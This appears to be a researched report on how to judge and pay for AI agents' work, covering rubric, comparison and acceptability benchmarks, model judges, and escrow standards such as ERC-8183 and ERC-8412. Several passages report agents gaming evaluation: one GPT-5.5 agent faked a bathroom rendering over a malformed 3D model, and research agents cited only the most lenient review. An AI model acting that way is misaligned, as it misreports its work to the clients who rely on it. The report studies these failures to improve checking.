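| Ten equal criteria, pass mark 80% | 9/10 = 90% | Accept |
| Analysis counts three times as much as presentation, pass mark 80% | (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 4 = 62.5% | Reject |
| Ten equal criteria, pass mark 80%, sound recommendation mandatory | 90%, but a mandatory criterion is unmet | Reject |

If all ten criteria have equal weight, presentation counts four times as much as analysis because the client wrote four times as many criteria about it. Grouping the criteria and weighting the groups avoids this. Making a criterion mandatory goes further, because good presentation can't make up for failing to meet it.

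If every criterion is mandatory, a single mistake by the judge can fail a perfect report. If a judge marks each criterion correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a perfect report passes all its criteria only about 60% of the time when there are 10, and about 36% of the time when there are 20. The client should therefore make a criterion mandatory only if failing it would make the work useless.

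*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses grouped and weighted criteria to grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agents had to work from scratch, without the original code. For each paper, the researchers spent several weeks writing a rubric with one of its authors. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total, or about 416 per paper, each narrow enough for an expert to check in less than 15 minutes.

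Each rubric is a tree in which a top-level requirement, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, branches into smaller and smaller ones. The judge marks only the smallest requirements, each of which covers whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, or whether the results match the paper. Each larger requirement gets the weighted average of the scores below it. Before grading, the researchers run the agent's code on a clean machine to separate real results from numbers the agent typed in.

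In April 2025, the best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. The score includes credit for partly finished work, so it doesn't mean the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. The models in this test are several generations old, so the scores don't describe current agents.

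### Comparing it blindly with a professional's work

A blind comparison needs no list of criteria, but it does need a second deliverable:

1. A professional and an agent do the same task from the same brief and files.
2. Someone removes names and other labels from the two deliverables.
3. An expert in the field reads the brief and both deliverables, and chooses the better one or declares a tie.
4. Other experts repeat the comparison, and the organizers count how often the agent's work wins or ties.

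*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI, which runs the benchmark, published 220 of them. Each model attempted each published task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

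At the benchmark's launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Newer models have probably passed that score. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims state-of-the-art results on professional work.

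The comparisons were not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok's output sometimes included its own name. Brand and Burnham also point out that outsiders don't know whether the experts judged like paying customers or looked mainly at superficial features.

A client who wants usable work may also not care which of two deliverables is better. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. These experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's work after all. They considered most of the rest, nearly half of the total, acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A client who paid only for wins and ties would have refused all of that usable work. An agent can also win a comparison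 with a deliverable that nobody should use, if the professional's was worse.

### Asking whether a reasonable client would accept it

The third method puts the client's practical question to the judge directly:

1. The judge reads the brief and the files that came with it.
2. The judge studies a professional's deliverable as an example of acceptable work.
3. The judge inspects the agent's deliverable and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.
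4. Several judges do this separately, give written reasons, and the majority decides.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses people to grade AI work on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had originally done for paying clients. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and music, and took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Three trained judges grade each AI deliverable, imagining they are a reasonable client rather than following their own taste.

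Their scale has three levels. At the lowest, the work is worse than the professional's and a reasonable client would refuse it. At the middle level, it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and the client would accept it. At the highest, the client would accept it and it is better overall than the professional's. The scale has no clear place for work that is slightly worse than the professional's but still acceptable, so two judges could agree about the quality of such work and still grade it differently.

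The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In the latest published results, from mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5. These results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models released since.

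These scores are far below the 74% on GDPval, but the grading method is only one possible reason. Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and many require design or video software, which agents still use poorly. A client can't tell from either score how often an agent will satisfy a different kind of brief.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable. But almost all the work was bad, and two judges who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. In a more informative test, judges chose which of two AI deliverables was better. With three possible answers, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and gave opposite answers only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on acceptability to fall as the agents' work becomes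 more complex.

The judges also had at most 20 minutes per deliverable and took 11.4 minutes on average. This is probably enough time to notice an empty file or a crude drawing, but a hidden mistake in a mechanical design could take much longer to find.

### Research that its own experts rejected

Research is especially hard to judge from a brief because nobody knows the right answer in advance. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found judges who had already studied the questions themselves. They took the questions from two papers that scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the same questions without seeing the papers, and scientists who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

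One question was how to understand and control the personas a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model for tables was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra credit for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did none of the engineering for the experiments.

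The reviewers rejected both papers. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the prediction paper 1 out of 6. Their main objections, and the criteria that might have caught each problem, were as follows:

| Objection | Paper | Criterion that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal exists | Prediction | "Every conclusion follows from the evidence" |
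| The agent seems to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied | Personas | "The paper justifies its choice of data" |
| A key measurement may be circular | Personas | "Each measurement captures what the paper claims it does" |
| The work adds little to earlier research | Prediction | "The paper makes an original contribution" |
| Readers can't easily tell what the agent did and found | Both | "A specialist can summarize the method and results after one reading" |

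A rubric with these criteria would therefore have worked, as long as an expert applied it. The reviewers already had a short one, since the NeurIPS form has separate marks for quality, clarity, significance and originality. Applying it still takes judgment, because someone has to know the earlier research to see that a contribution is not original.

A rubric about the engineering would have given the opposite impression, because the agents' code ran and one script could reproduce every result in a paper. *PaperBench* can also check whether the results are right, because its agents repeat finished research. For an open question, the client can't list the expected results beforehand.

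The agents also broke a rule that a program could check. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for that without review. So the client needs both simple mandatory checks and an expert's opinion of the whole paper.

The study covered only two papers, so it can't show how often agents fail at research. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But a second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same problems. The reviewers also credited the agents with first hypotheses that resembled their own and a minor finding of interest in each paper.

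### How closely model judges agree with experts

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks also test a model as a judge. The fairest standard for the model's agreement with experts is how often experts agree with each other.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how closely experts agreed with each other and with a model judge. They scored each verdict 1 for preferring the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for preferring the professional's. Agreement between two judges is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a judge who prefers the model's work and one who calls a tie count as half agreeing. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and the model judge.

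Neither figure is very high, though the five-point gap between them looks small. Two judges who picked one of the three verdicts at random would score about 56%. A benchmark can still get a useful result by averaging hundreds of such verdicts, but a client with a single report can't, and another expert may judge that report differently.

*PaperBench*'s model judge, based on o3-mini, had a more limited job because it marked one narrow criterion at a time. Starace and colleagues compared its marks with human marks using the F1 score, which is high only if the judge passes most of the right work and little of the wrong work. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. It cost about $66 per submission, while a human expert needed tens of hours. The choice of model makes a large difference, since the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.59.

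Model judges have several known biases. The model judge in GDPval is based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. A model judge can also favor the longer of two answers, or the one in a particular position. The client can detect position bias by swapping the two deliverables and running the judge again to see whether its verdict changes.

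### Do model judges share the provider's blind spots?

If the provider's model doesn't notice a mistake while doing the work, a similar model may not notice it when judging. The best available data on this objection come from the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge that opens both deliverables in the proper applications and inspects them as a client would. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about as much work from four earlier models as the human judges had. They then used it on two newer models:

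| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the model judge | Highest possible share of correct acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

The figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that the human verdicts are right and that the model judge accepted everything the humans accepted. Even then, at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables the judge accepted were unacceptable.

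The Center for AI Safety says that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and malformed, so it produced an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this, and an agent that struggles with 3D software may never open it.

Along with shared weaknesses, the way the researchers set the judge's strictness may be part of the explanation. They used work from weaker models, and most of that work was obviously bad. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their work may pass the same threshold despite serious faults. In either case, a client should test a model judge again whenever the provider changes its model.

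Other evidence is more favorable to model judges. The same judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. So it may be good enough for choosing between two providers, though not for deciding whether to accept a particular deliverable. The Center for AI Safety also got better work by having a separate critic agent inspect each deliverable and send it back for revision, so a model can find at least some of the faults in another model's work.

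In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each agent could send its paper to a subagent that received only the finished document and a review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made, including the hand-picked traits and the unsupported conclusion. But both papers deserved rejection, so a judge that rejected everything would have done just as well.

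The agents made poor use of these reviews. They mostly responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and hardly changed the research. One outside reviewing tool, more lenient than the others, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports. A provider shouldn't be able to consult several judges and show the client only the most favorable review.

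The objection is strongest where a judge needs skills that current models lack, as with 3D designs, and weaker for narrow questions about text or code. Using a judge from a different developer keeps a model from favoring its own answers, but that judge may also struggle with 3D software. To check 3D designs, the client needs a person who can use the software, or must at least specifically instruct the judge to inspect the underlying file.

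### Do finer criteria help?

Splitting a large judgment into small ones has made some work practical to grade. *PaperBench*'s judge could check whether a particular experiment had run, whereas giving one verdict on a whole research project would have been difficult. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, also has a model check answers against a rubric. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the rubric consists of relatively objective facts.

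Detailed rubrics worked less well for creative work. Mazeika and colleagues tried them for the Remote Labor Index and dropped them because a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards. An animated advertisement might have the right length, voice and logo and still look amateurish. Adding "the video looks professional" to the rubric would bring back the overall judgment that the criteria were meant to replace.

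Long lists can also hide the most important faults. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews raised most of the experts' main criticisms but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The agents needed to know which two or three faults were fatal to the paper, and more criteria would not have helped with that.

None of these studies had the same judges grade the same work with both coarse and fine criteria, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is only suggestive. It favors fine criteria when the parts largely determine the value of the whole, as in a tax return. For a design or an argument, the client can use a short list of mandatory criteria and then ask an expert for an overall verdict with written reasons.

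### Vague briefs and real differences about quality

Two judges may disagree because they read the brief differently, or because they read it the same way but rate the work differently. Suppose one judge rejects the ticket client's report over how it handles prices, while another accepts it. If they disagree about whether "recommend what to change" includes prices, the brief is vague. If they agree that it does, but one finds the price comparison too superficial, they disagree about quality.

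To find out whether judges disagree about what the brief requires or about the quality of the work, the client can ask each judge to list the requirements before looking at the work. If the lists differ, the client can settle the difference and ask the judges to assess the work again. Any disagreement that remains is probably about quality.

Vague briefs also make the work worse. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened some GDPval briefs to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower on these versions. GDPval's normal briefs are unusually complete, and graders considered 89% of the published ones well specified. Clients who write less careful briefs can expect worse results than those reflected in the headline scores.

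The best way to fix a vague brief is to ask someone who knows what it means. For *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues got clarifications from each paper's original authors and gave them to the agents along with the paper. They sometimes also gave the judge extra reference information. Adding more judges wouldn't have solved this problem, because they could all have misread the brief in the same way.

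Adding judges helps with disagreements about quality. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. It also helps to give judges an example of acceptable work and a common point of view. The Remote Labor Index does this by giving them professional deliverables for comparison and asking them to judge as a "reasonable client" would.

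Even experts with the same form and instructions sometimes disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A split verdict on ambitious work therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one of the judges was careless.

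Careful judging also uses up much of the time an agent saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than professionals. Once an expert had reviewed each deliverable and redone the unsatisfactory ones, the process was only 1.12 times faster than having professionals do everything. One review cost about $86, while doing the task by hand cost about $361. Three independent reviews would cost about $258, over 70% of the cost of doing the task by hand.

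## Who decides whether the work is accepted and paid for?

Once payment depends on a verdict, each side has a reason to prefer a particular judge. Two companies that know each other can argue, compromise or go to court. An agent that hires another agent for $50 may not know who operates the other agent or in which country. Several groups therefore propose holding the money in escrow, often in a smart contract, a blockchain program that releases funds by fixed rules. The rules determine who gives the verdict and who gets the money if nobody gives one.

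### A job under ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for such escrow contracts on Ethereum. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The evaluator is a single blockchain address that the client names when creating the job. This address can belong to a person, a company or another smart contract, and the client can also name its own address.

Suppose the ticket client offers $50 in digital dollars for the report about the queue. The job starts as Open, and only these changes are possible:

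| From | To | Who can cause the change | What happens to the $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Funded | The client, once there is a price and a provider | Goes into escrow |
| Open | Rejected | The client | Never left the client |
| Funded | Submitted | The provider | Stays in escrow |
| Funded | Rejected | The evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Funded | Expired | Anyone, after the deadline | Returns to the client |
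| Submitted | Completed | The evaluator | Goes to the provider, minus any fee |
| Submitted | Rejected | The evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Submitted | Expired | Anyone, after the deadline | Returns to the client |

The states Completed, Rejected and Expired are final. When the provider submits the report, the contract receives only a 32-byte reference, such as a digest, so the report itself has to reach the client and the evaluator some other way.

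### What follows from the rules

Only one of the eight changes pays the provider, and only the evaluator can make it. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work arbitrarily and that the contract has no process for disputes. The evaluator can attach a reason to the verdict but doesn't have to. The job has a text description but doesn't have to list acceptance criteria, so an outsider often can't tell from the record whether a rejection was fair.

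A client who is also the evaluator can read the report, reject it, take back the $50 and keep the report. It can also reject the job and take the money back before the provider submits anything. Crapis and colleagues say that the provider is safe once it starts work because the client can no longer withdraw the money, but that isn't true when the client is the evaluator.

Even if the provider delivers on time, such a client can get a refund without rejecting the work, as long as the evaluator does nothing until the deadline. Submitting the work doesn't extend the deadline, so the provider bears the risk that an honest evaluator is offline. The evaluator can still accept the work after the deadline, but only if nobody has claimed the refund first. A provider should therefore refuse a job whose deadline leaves little time for evaluation.

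One critic in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread would make payment the default, because disputes should be rare in a healthy market. A provider could then be paid for an empty file if nobody opened it before the deadline. Another participant suggested returning a rejected job to the Funded state, so that the provider could fix a small fault or someone else could try.

The client can also attach a hook, an extra program that runs before and after most steps and can block them. If the hook blocks completion, the evaluator's approval has no effect. The client then gets the money back after the deadline, because hooks can't block refunds. The sample code accepts only hooks that an administrator has approved, but the standard doesn't require this. A provider has to inspect the hook as carefully as the description of the job.

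The client faces a different danger if the provider secretly controls the evaluator. Participants in the *ERC-8183* thread describe a provider that submits worthless work from one address and approves it from another. The job ends as Completed and looks normal. A contract can require the two addresses to differ, but it can't verify that they belong to different people. The false success may also improve the provider's reputation. ERC-8004, the Ethereum draft standard that Crapis and colleagues recommend for reputation, warns that fake identities can still inflate an agent's ratings.

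The sample code can also pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only if the evaluator accepts the work, which creates an incentive to accept it. With a 5% fee, the evaluator of the queue report would earn $2.50 for accepting it and nothing for rejecting it. A fixed fee paid for both acceptances and rejections would remove this incentive. The code also omits a safeguard in the written standard, which requires the client to state the expected price when funding the job. Without this safeguard, a provider could raise the price just before the client pays, up to the amount the client has authorized the contract to take.

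The contract has no verdict for "not enough evidence". When this came up during a test job, participants in the *ERC-8183* thread preferred to handle it in the evaluator's own software. An evaluator who can't decide must still accept the work, reject it or let the job expire, and the last two refund the client.

### Fixing the criteria before the work arrives

*ERC-8412* addresses a gap in ERC-8183, which doesn't record what the evaluator was supposed to check. Before any evidence exists, the client registers a digest of the acceptance criteria and a short list of obligations. Each obligation has two bits that record whether it is required and whether someone may waive it. The registration also names the verifier and sets an expiry time.

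After the work arrives, the verifier gives an overall verdict and marks every obligation as MET, WAIVED, UNMET or NOT_APPLICABLE. Two bits can represent four values, so the marks for eight obligations fit into 16 bits, or two bytes. For the queue report, the marks might be:

| Obligation | Type | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The figures match the scan log | Required | MET |
| The recommendation follows from the figures | Required | UNMET |
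| The report has a chart of arrivals | Optional, waivable | WAIVED |

If the verifier tries to record "Satisfied" with these marks, the contract rejects the whole entry because a required obligation is marked UNMET. The verifier has to change the verdict or claim that the recommendation follows from the figures. It can make that claim falsely, since the contract has no access to the report. But anyone who has the report and the criteria can then identify the specific false statement, which they couldn't do if the verifier had recorded only "complete".

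According to the draft, the gap between a matching digest and acceptable work is most serious in systems that take a deposit from a losing provider. If a client only withholds payment, both sides keep what they had. But taking a deposit moves money based on a finding that nothing on the record can contradict. Adding judges doesn't help, because even a unanimous panel may have applied unwritten criteria.

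A reviewer pointed out that publishing a digest of the criteria in advance is an ordinary commitment, and that Ethereum already has a proposed standard for it. The author agreed and now presents the itemized marks and the rule about required obligations as the new part.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

The draft compares unrecorded criteria to outcome switching, a known problem in medical trials. A trial may measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, pain or days in hospital. If researchers choose which ones to emphasize after seeing the data, they can make a useless treatment look effective. To prevent this, researchers register their outcomes before the trial begins, and leading medical journals have required registration since July 2005.

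*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether researchers kept to their registered outcomes in every trial that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol from before the trial started or, if there was none, the registry entry from that time, and compared its outcomes with those in the published report. A second researcher checked the comparison, and a senior academic repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correct if the report declared the change.

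| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned main outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes added without a declaration | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials that needed a correction | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Correction letters that journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

Goldacre and colleagues spent one to seven hours on each trial. Two of the five journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected every letter. Letters that were published appeared after a median delay of 99 days. The researchers later learned that they had made two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies.

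So registration alone hadn't stopped outcome switching, at least in 2015, because hardly anyone compared the plan with the report. ERC-8412 automates part of that comparison. A verifier can't silently drop an obligation, because the contract requires a mark for each one. But someone checking the queue report has to judge whether its recommendation follows from its figures, whereas Goldacre and colleagues only had to establish whether an outcome appeared in a report.

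In a companion paper on the replies to the letters, Goldacre and colleagues describe a trial with several conflicting sets of "prespecified" outcomes, registered in different places around the same time. A client could likewise register both a strict and a lenient list of criteria, then later choose whichever suited it. The escrow contract should therefore name which registration counts.

### Faults that reviewers found in ERC-8412

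If the verifier records nothing before the expiry time, anyone can close the case as expired, and payment systems must then treat the obligations as not satisfied. A reviewer of *ERC-8412* noticed that the early rules allowed both a verdict and a closure at the exact second of expiry. Someone could close the case and trigger a refund, and the verifier could then replace the closure with "Satisfied" in the same block. On a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds, about one in 12 freely chosen expiry times coincides with a block. *ERC-8412* now separates the period for verdicts from the period for closures and makes every recorded result final.

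The same reviewer later found a case in which the verifier can't record the correct verdict. Suppose the client will accept the work only if it meets every required obligation and at least two optional ones. The provider meets all the required ones and one optional one, the chart. The other optional obligation is a comparison with last year's queue, but there was no event last year, so the verifier marks it NOT_APPLICABLE. Only one optional obligation is met, so the verdict should be "NotSatisfied". But the contract allows "NotSatisfied" or "Indeterminate" only if at least one obligation is UNMET, and none is.

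The verifier's only remaining choice is "Satisfied", which is wrong under the client's rule. The contract would probably accept that verdict, because it checks only that no required obligation is UNMET. The client's full rule is in a document outside the blockchain. Anyone with a copy can check the rule, but nobody enforces it. The reviewer suggested removing the UNMET condition on "NotSatisfied".

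Another participant found that the expiry time can cut off an appeal. The verifier may be a contract that runs an appeal process, and it can record only one verdict, after the process ends. The client must set the expiry time before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute. If the appeal is still running at that time, anyone can close the case and the provider goes unpaid, even if it was about to win. The participant proposed requiring an expiry time that covers the longest possible appeal, or adding a separate result for pending cases. By 23 October 2026, the author had not answered either of the last two objections.

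### Choosing and disciplining the judge

Fixed criteria still need someone to apply them. The proposals for choosing that judge rely on different penalties and have different weaknesses:

| Judge | What discourages a dishonest verdict | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator chosen by the client | Its reputation, if it has one | The evaluator may be the client, or the provider under another address |
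| An evaluator drawn at random from a pool | A deposit, and uncertainty about who will get the job | One party may own much of the pool |
| A weighted group of verifiers | Deposits, and the loss of future influence | Members may collude or keep unwelcome verdicts to themselves |
| A challenge game | Anyone can win money by exposing an error | Nobody may bother to look |
| A vote by token holders | Voters in the minority lose money | A few large holders may decide the vote |
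| A professional arbitrator | Professional rules, and courts that can set aside corrupt decisions | An honest mistake usually stands, and the fee may exceed the price of the job |

One project in the *ERC-8183* thread assigns jobs to evaluators at random, so the client can no longer appoint itself as evaluator. Evaluators deposit tokens and wait about 24 hours before they can receive jobs, and larger deposits give them better odds of being chosen. A provider can still join the pool under other addresses. If it holds 10% of the deposits, it will judge its own work in about one job in ten, and over 20 jobs it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once.

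The project can take an evaluator's deposit as a penalty, but someone first has to decide that the evaluator was wrong, and that person needs criteria and supervision too. A less valuable deposit is also a weaker threat, and on the project's test network, evaluators got their tokens for free.

**Weighted groups.** *ERC-8353* is a draft standard in which several verifiers assess a claim, such as "this report meets the criteria". Each verifier's weight depends on its own verified record, and the claim becomes trusted when the combined weight is large enough. The party that makes or benefits from the claim can't contribute weight. This rule excludes the party's known address, but not a second address that nobody connects with it.

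The draft specifies little else. Each system must set its own formula for weights, trust threshold, penalty sizes and process for settling disputes about withdrawn claims. Two systems could therefore follow the standard and still offer very different protection.

The draft's author also warns against counting repeated checks of one verdict as separate opinions. If a thousand people confirm that a verdict's signature is valid, there is still only one judgment of the work. The discussion also showed that a valid signature can be of little use. A participant who runs a review service posted a signed verdict as a demonstration but left out most of its content. When others asked for the full text, the participant found that all three servers holding it had dropped it. The signature was still valid, but even the signer could not reconstruct the text.

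Verifiers can also hide a verdict by never publishing it. A public log can reveal that someone removed an entry, but not a verdict that nobody entered. The draft's author says this problem is unsolved in his own system too. A client can reduce the risk by refusing to pay until it receives the verdict.

**Challenge games.** Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose to accept work unless somebody objects. The process has these steps:

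1. The client publishes the task, its data and the rules for checking it.
2. The provider pays a deposit, does the work and publishes the result with its evidence.
3. During a fixed period, anyone can challenge the result by paying a deposit and explaining the error.
4. The system selects one or more verifiers, who rule for the provider or the challenger. The loser forfeits its deposit.
5. Anyone can challenge the ruling in the same way, and new verifiers decide. The process ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged.

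For this to work, a challenger must expect to profit. If the provider's deposit is B, a challenge costs F, and the challenger thinks the result is wrong with probability P, then the average profit is PB − F, so the deposit must exceed F/P. Suppose a proper check of the queue report costs $20. The provider must deposit more than $200 if one report in ten is wrong, and more than $2,000 if one in a hundred is wrong, for a job that pays $50. So the better providers are in general, the less reason anyone has to check them. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to check work regardless of profit.

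Their condition doesn't support their other conclusion, that cheating is never profitable for the provider. A deposit of $250 meets the challenger's condition, because it is more than $200. If a provider that cheats has a 10% chance of losing that deposit, it loses $25 on average. But if cheating saves the provider $40 of work, it still gains $15 on average. As well as covering the challenger's costs, the deposit has to be large enough that the provider's average loss from cheating exceeds its gain, as with the penalties for spot checks.

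The argument also holds only if someone can demonstrate every error at a reasonable cost. Shi and Joo accept that real systems would have to exclude tasks where this isn't possible, though they present the protocol as a way to verify "arbitrary tasks". A challenger could demonstrate that an average in the queue report was miscalculated, but might not be able to demonstrate that a recommendation was weak. If the verifiers all miss the same kind of error, an honest challenger who reports it loses its deposit, and others learn not to object. The paper contains no results from a working system.

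UMA is a blockchain service that settles questions for other systems, including the prediction market Polymarket. Someone pays a deposit to propose an answer, which others can dispute. If the dispute escalates, holders of UMA's token vote, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake. This punishes careless voters, but it also rewards all voters for predicting the majority instead of judging the case.

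A participant in the *ERC-8412* thread gave figures for Polymarket disputes in 2026, but nobody else there checked them. The median time from the first dispute to a resolution was 3.3 hours. When a second dispute sent the question to a vote, the median rose to 88.5 hours (almost four days). Of 2,666 disputed markets, 323 (12%) had at least two disputes. Polymarket questions have a short list of possible answers, so a vote on whether a 40-page report is good enough could take longer, or the voters might not read the report.

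**Arbitration.** The American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. According to The Paypers, it lets two agents attach terms, the governing law and a dispute procedure to a purchase. It needs no blockchain and works alongside existing payment systems. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) adds that the protocol records which terms an agent accepted and holds riskier choices until a person approves them. For example, letting an agent spend $3,000 on a holiday does not by itself approve a non-refundable ticket.

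An arbitrator can hear witnesses, read the whole report and interpret a vague brief, which no contract on a blockchain can do. US courts can set aside an award for corruption or evident bias, but they rarely correct a mistake about the facts or the quality of the work. For a $50 report, the arbitrator's fee would probably be a larger problem than this limited court review. The Association earns money from arbitration, so it has an interest in agents choosing it.

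Other proposals add a review by people between the evaluator's decision and a formal hearing. AgentBond's developer describes one in the *ERC-8183* thread, where three reviewers compare the request, the agent's program and the output, and two of them decide. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026) reports a similar plan from November, in which an escrow contract would send disputes about quality to human reviewers. Three reviewers are harder to bribe than one, but human reviewers would also need to be paid.

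### How much real use is there?

Nearly all the evidence of use comes from people who promote these systems. One developer says in the *ERC-8183* thread that a payment wallet called CardZero has run its own version of the standard on a live network since April 2026, and gives as an example a complete test job with five transactions. In the same thread, the developer of the system with random draws called this the first production deployment they knew of. That system was still on a test network and had suspended deposits while it prepared for an outside security audit.

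Moen (2026), in *BNB Chain Launches First Live ERC-8183 SDK for AI Agent Commerce*, reports BNB Chain's claim to have released the first working implementation in March, with UMA handling disputes. That implementation was also running on a test network then. In the *ERC-8183* thread, the operator of another service says it has run a similar system outside the blockchain since December 2025 and has 20,000 agents. The operator says the evaluator was the hardest part to build, and that low-effort submissions soon filled the market when it didn't screen providers.

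The Legal Context Protocol has better-known supporters, including Google, IBM and Circle as founding contributors. Its promoters cite a projection that AI agents could handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028, worth over $15 trillion. Neither is evidence that an arbitrator has decided a case under the protocol.

Even a large transaction count might include few payments between independent parties. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), an Internet-Draft, cites a study of agent payments over 280 days. The study classified 21% of the payments as fictitious and another 64% as transfers within a group of linked accounts. If that is typical, only about 15% of agent payments are between independent parties. The study covered agent payments in general, not ERC-8183 jobs.

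### How contract law treats imperfect work

Courts have ruled on disputes over delivered work for centuries. The best-known American case on nearly correct work is *Jacob and Youngs v. Kent*, which New York's highest court decided in 1921. Jacob and Youngs had built a country house for George Kent at a cost of about $77,000. The contract called for pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania, but much of the installed pipe came from other factories. The builders offered evidence that this pipe was just as good. Most of it was already inside the walls, so replacing it would have meant tearing down large parts of the house. Kent refused to pay the last $3,483.46.

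The court ruled for the builders by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a small and innocent departure from a contract doesn't always cost the builder the whole payment. The owner can deduct the resulting loss in value, which here was close to nothing. Lawyers call this rule substantial performance. The three dissenting judges thought Kent was entitled to the pipe he had ordered, whatever his reasons. Cardozo agreed that an owner can insist on every detail, but said the contract has to make that clear.

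The case would have ended differently under an escrow contract. If "Reading pipe" had been a required obligation under ERC-8412, the verifier would have had to mark it UNMET and could not have recorded "Satisfied". ERC-8183 cannot pay the provider $3,400 and return the rest, so Kent would have received the whole sum. The two sides could have avoided this by making the obligation waivable or by requiring "Reading pipe or pipe of equal quality". Marking an obligation as required might count as insisting on it in Cardozo's terms, but whoever marked it may not have considered the consequences.

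US law is stricter about goods. Under the perfect tender rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, a buyer may reject goods that fail to match the contract in any respect. The seller can often correct the fault, especially if the delivery date hasn't passed. ERC-8183 is as strict but doesn't let the seller correct the work, because a rejection is final. It is unclear whether a program or report written by an agent counts as goods, and a custom-made report looks more like a service.

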